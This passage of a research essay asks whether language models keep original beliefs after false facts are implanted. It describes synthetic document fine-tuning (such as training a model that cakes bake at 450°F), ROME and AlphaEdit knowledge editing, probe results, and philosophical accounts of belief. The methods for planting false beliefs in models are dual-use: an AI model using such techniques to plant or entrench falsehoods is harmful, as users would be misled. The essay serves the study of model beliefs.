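An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests how to do this. They trained a model on conversations whose opening instructions called a claim false but told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer treated the claim as true. A tester could train a model to give R under similar instructions, check that it doesn't give R without them, and then include R in the speed comparison. If the model learned to assert R as quickly as it returned to P, practice would be enough to explain how quickly it returned to P.

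Merely labelling R as false might not work. Slocum and colleagues also put warnings at the top of their training documents that the contents were false, but the model still took on all but the most absurd claims.

### Experiments on trained-in claims

No published study appears to have run the full comparison, with P, Q, a matched R, arbitrary facts and a second return to Q. Researchers have instead either challenged implanted claims without retraining the model, or trained it on something unrelated and recorded which answer replaced Q.

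Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough challenges. They mainly used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

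Most claims survived these challenges, except some that contradicted basic knowledge. Claims that the researchers put only in the prompt influenced the model's work, but the model often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept any facts listed in a special section of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave up those facts when someone disputed them over several turns.

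Slocum and colleagues came closest to reversing an implanted belief with a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, which the model often accepted. But for most kinds of claim, a search result supporting the falsehood moved the original model about as far towards the falsehood. If the implanted model had still been inclined towards P, it should have accepted the truth more readily than the original model accepted the falsehood. The result therefore gives no sign of a hidden preference for P, though both models may simply have accepted whatever the search result contained.

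Measurements of the model's internal activity are also consistent with a real change in belief for the more plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter kind of probe, which they trained on a smaller model, still identified most implanted claims as false, but not the most plausible ones. They note that a model may represent two statements differently without disbelieving either.

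#### When Q fades, does P come back?

Knowledge editing changes a particular answer by directly altering selected weights. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) took 50 facts for which GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, had a clear first choice of answer. They used an editing method called ROME to replace each true answer with a false one. For example, they changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. They then fine-tuned the edited model on ordinary web text.

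| Stage | Two most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After editing | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning | Apple 30%, Intel 18% |
| After 0.8 epochs | Intel 18%, Apple 13% |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 15% |

Weakening the edit made the false answer less likely but didn't bring back "Microsoft". On average across the 50 facts, related answers became more probable as the false answer, Q, became less so, while the original answer, P, stayed improbable. If the edit had only hidden a belief in P, weakening it should have revealed P more often. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the earlier knowledge.

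Their filtering of the web text weakens that conclusion. To avoid teaching the answers, they removed every text containing an important word from the question or the true answer. The remaining text could mention Intel but not Microsoft, which may have favoured Intel. Even without this problem, P's failure to return wouldn't show how quickly the model would learn P from examples that state it. The table also shows why R needs careful matching. After the edit, Nokia had a probability of 0.4% and Microsoft less than 0.1%, so an answer that had never been the model's first choice would have started with a higher probability than P.

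Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of models, edits and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generally weakened the edits, but the original answer didn't always return. In one example, a model's answer for where an artist worked changed from Paris to Philadelphia after editing, then to London after fine-tuning. In another, the answer changed from India to Poland after editing, then back to India after fine-tuning. Edits to common words such as "English" tended to last longer than edits to rare ones, so R should match P in how common it is as well as in subject.

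One of their scores allows a rough check on whether P generally came back. It measures the share of edited facts for which the model gives Q a higher probability than P. Llama-2 scored 20% on a sample of these facts before editing. Editing 100 or 1,000 facts with a method called AlphaEdit raised the score to at least 99%, and fine-tuning all the weights then lowered it to between 48% and 49%. If the original preferences had fully returned, the score should have fallen to about 20%, while a model with no preference between P and Q would score 50%. The average therefore looks more like the loss of Q than the return of P, although it could hide a mixture of facts that reverted and facts that stayed edited.

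In the online discussion of his work with Deeb, Roger cited a post as evidence that unrelated fine-tuning could probably make a model lose the invented birthdays. That is relevant to how long the trained claim Q lasts, but it can't show a return to the earlier claim P, because the invented people had no earlier birthdays for the model to return to.

### Stored belief and readiness to believe

Even a perfectly controlled return advantage would need interpreting, because philosophers disagree about what a belief is. *Belief*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual starting point, which is that to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it. For example, people believe they have heads even when they are thinking about something else.

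In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. Someone with a dispositional belief already holds it and can call it to mind, while someone with a disposition to believe is ready to form a belief they don't yet have. For example, a person who has never wondered whether a giraffe could fit in a filing cabinet will deny it as soon as someone asks. They may not have held that belief before the question, but they already had everything they needed to form it.

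If a model returns quickly to P, it may have believed P all along while the training on Q prevented it from expressing that belief, or it may have lost the belief and been ready to form it again. Relearning speed measures how little training the model needs, and a model that is very ready to believe P can need very little. There is much the same ambiguity about whether a model retained latent knowledge or relearned it quickly, but resolving that wouldn't completely settle whether the model had kept its belief.

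A model can keep information about P without taking P to be true, much as a person who changes their mind usually remembers what they used to think. In a comment on the philosophy blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Daniel Weiskopf says that a memory need only be an accessible trace of information, while a belief also requires the person to endorse it. Slocum and colleagues recorded a similar case in a model reasoning about cakes. The model still had access to the original answer, since it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, but it argued for the implanted answer, 450°F, and settled on it.

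### Belief as a pattern

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel puts less weight on what is stored. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he says that to believe something is to have a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel, whereas the more common view is that it is to have a certain kind of representation. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* illustrates his view with Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person has many tendencies, such as being ready to say so and to agree when others say so, and no single one of them is the belief.

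A person can have only part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they weren't. He argues that it isn't quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. Their state is in between, and there may be no better answer to what they really believe than a description of how they judge and act.

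One of Slocum and colleagues' models was in a similar position after they trained it to accept the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. If the model quickly relearned the inverse square law, that would add one more tendency to a mixed pattern, but it wouldn't show that one of these behaviours was sincere and the other a pretence.

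Schwitzgebel's account is harder to apply to language models where it concerns feelings, because nobody has established whether models have any. Testers can examine only how a model acts and reasons. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations may give relearning more weight than Schwitzgebel would, since it can be evidence of what the weights store. But they would still have to explain what makes a stored answer a belief rather than a memory of an answer the model has rejected.

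### Is a response to retraining a present disposition?

Someone who defines belief by dispositions could reject the relearning test altogether, because a thing's dispositions depend on its current state. Sand isn't fragile, even though melting it can produce fragile glass. A relearning test changes the weights, so the answer that follows reflects the dispositions of the changed model. Enough training would also make the model assert R, but that wouldn't show that it already believes R.

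One reply is that the ease of the change does depend on the present weights. With a small learning rate η, a single step of training on an answer a raises the logarithm of its probability by approximately

η × ‖∇ log p(a)‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's current weights. Two models that both assert Q can therefore differ, before any retraining, in how readily they would learn P. This answers the charge that the test reveals nothing about the present model. But a readiness to learn P is still only a readiness, which puts it on the wrong side of Audi's distinction.

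A better reply depends on what the retraining adds. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it won't break when dropped, and unwrapping it doesn't create the fragility. Retraining is like unwrapping when it restores P for independent held-out facts, because the relearning data can't have supplied those answers. Training the model directly on P is more like melting sand to make glass, because it supplies the answer the tester is looking for. So the objection works against the speed comparison between P and R but not against recovery on held-out facts.

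The retraining may still uncover only a tendency to say P when asked. To look for more of the pattern, a tester could use a single form of question to briefly train one copy of the cake model to answer 350°F and another to answer a third temperature. Both copies would then write oven code, give kitchen safety advice and criticise recipes. If 350°F reappeared across these tasks while the third temperature appeared only in answers to the trained question, the model would probably have kept more than a remembered number. But other knowledge that supports P could also make it spread this way, so the tester would need to repeat the comparison with invented facts whose consequences the model had also learned.
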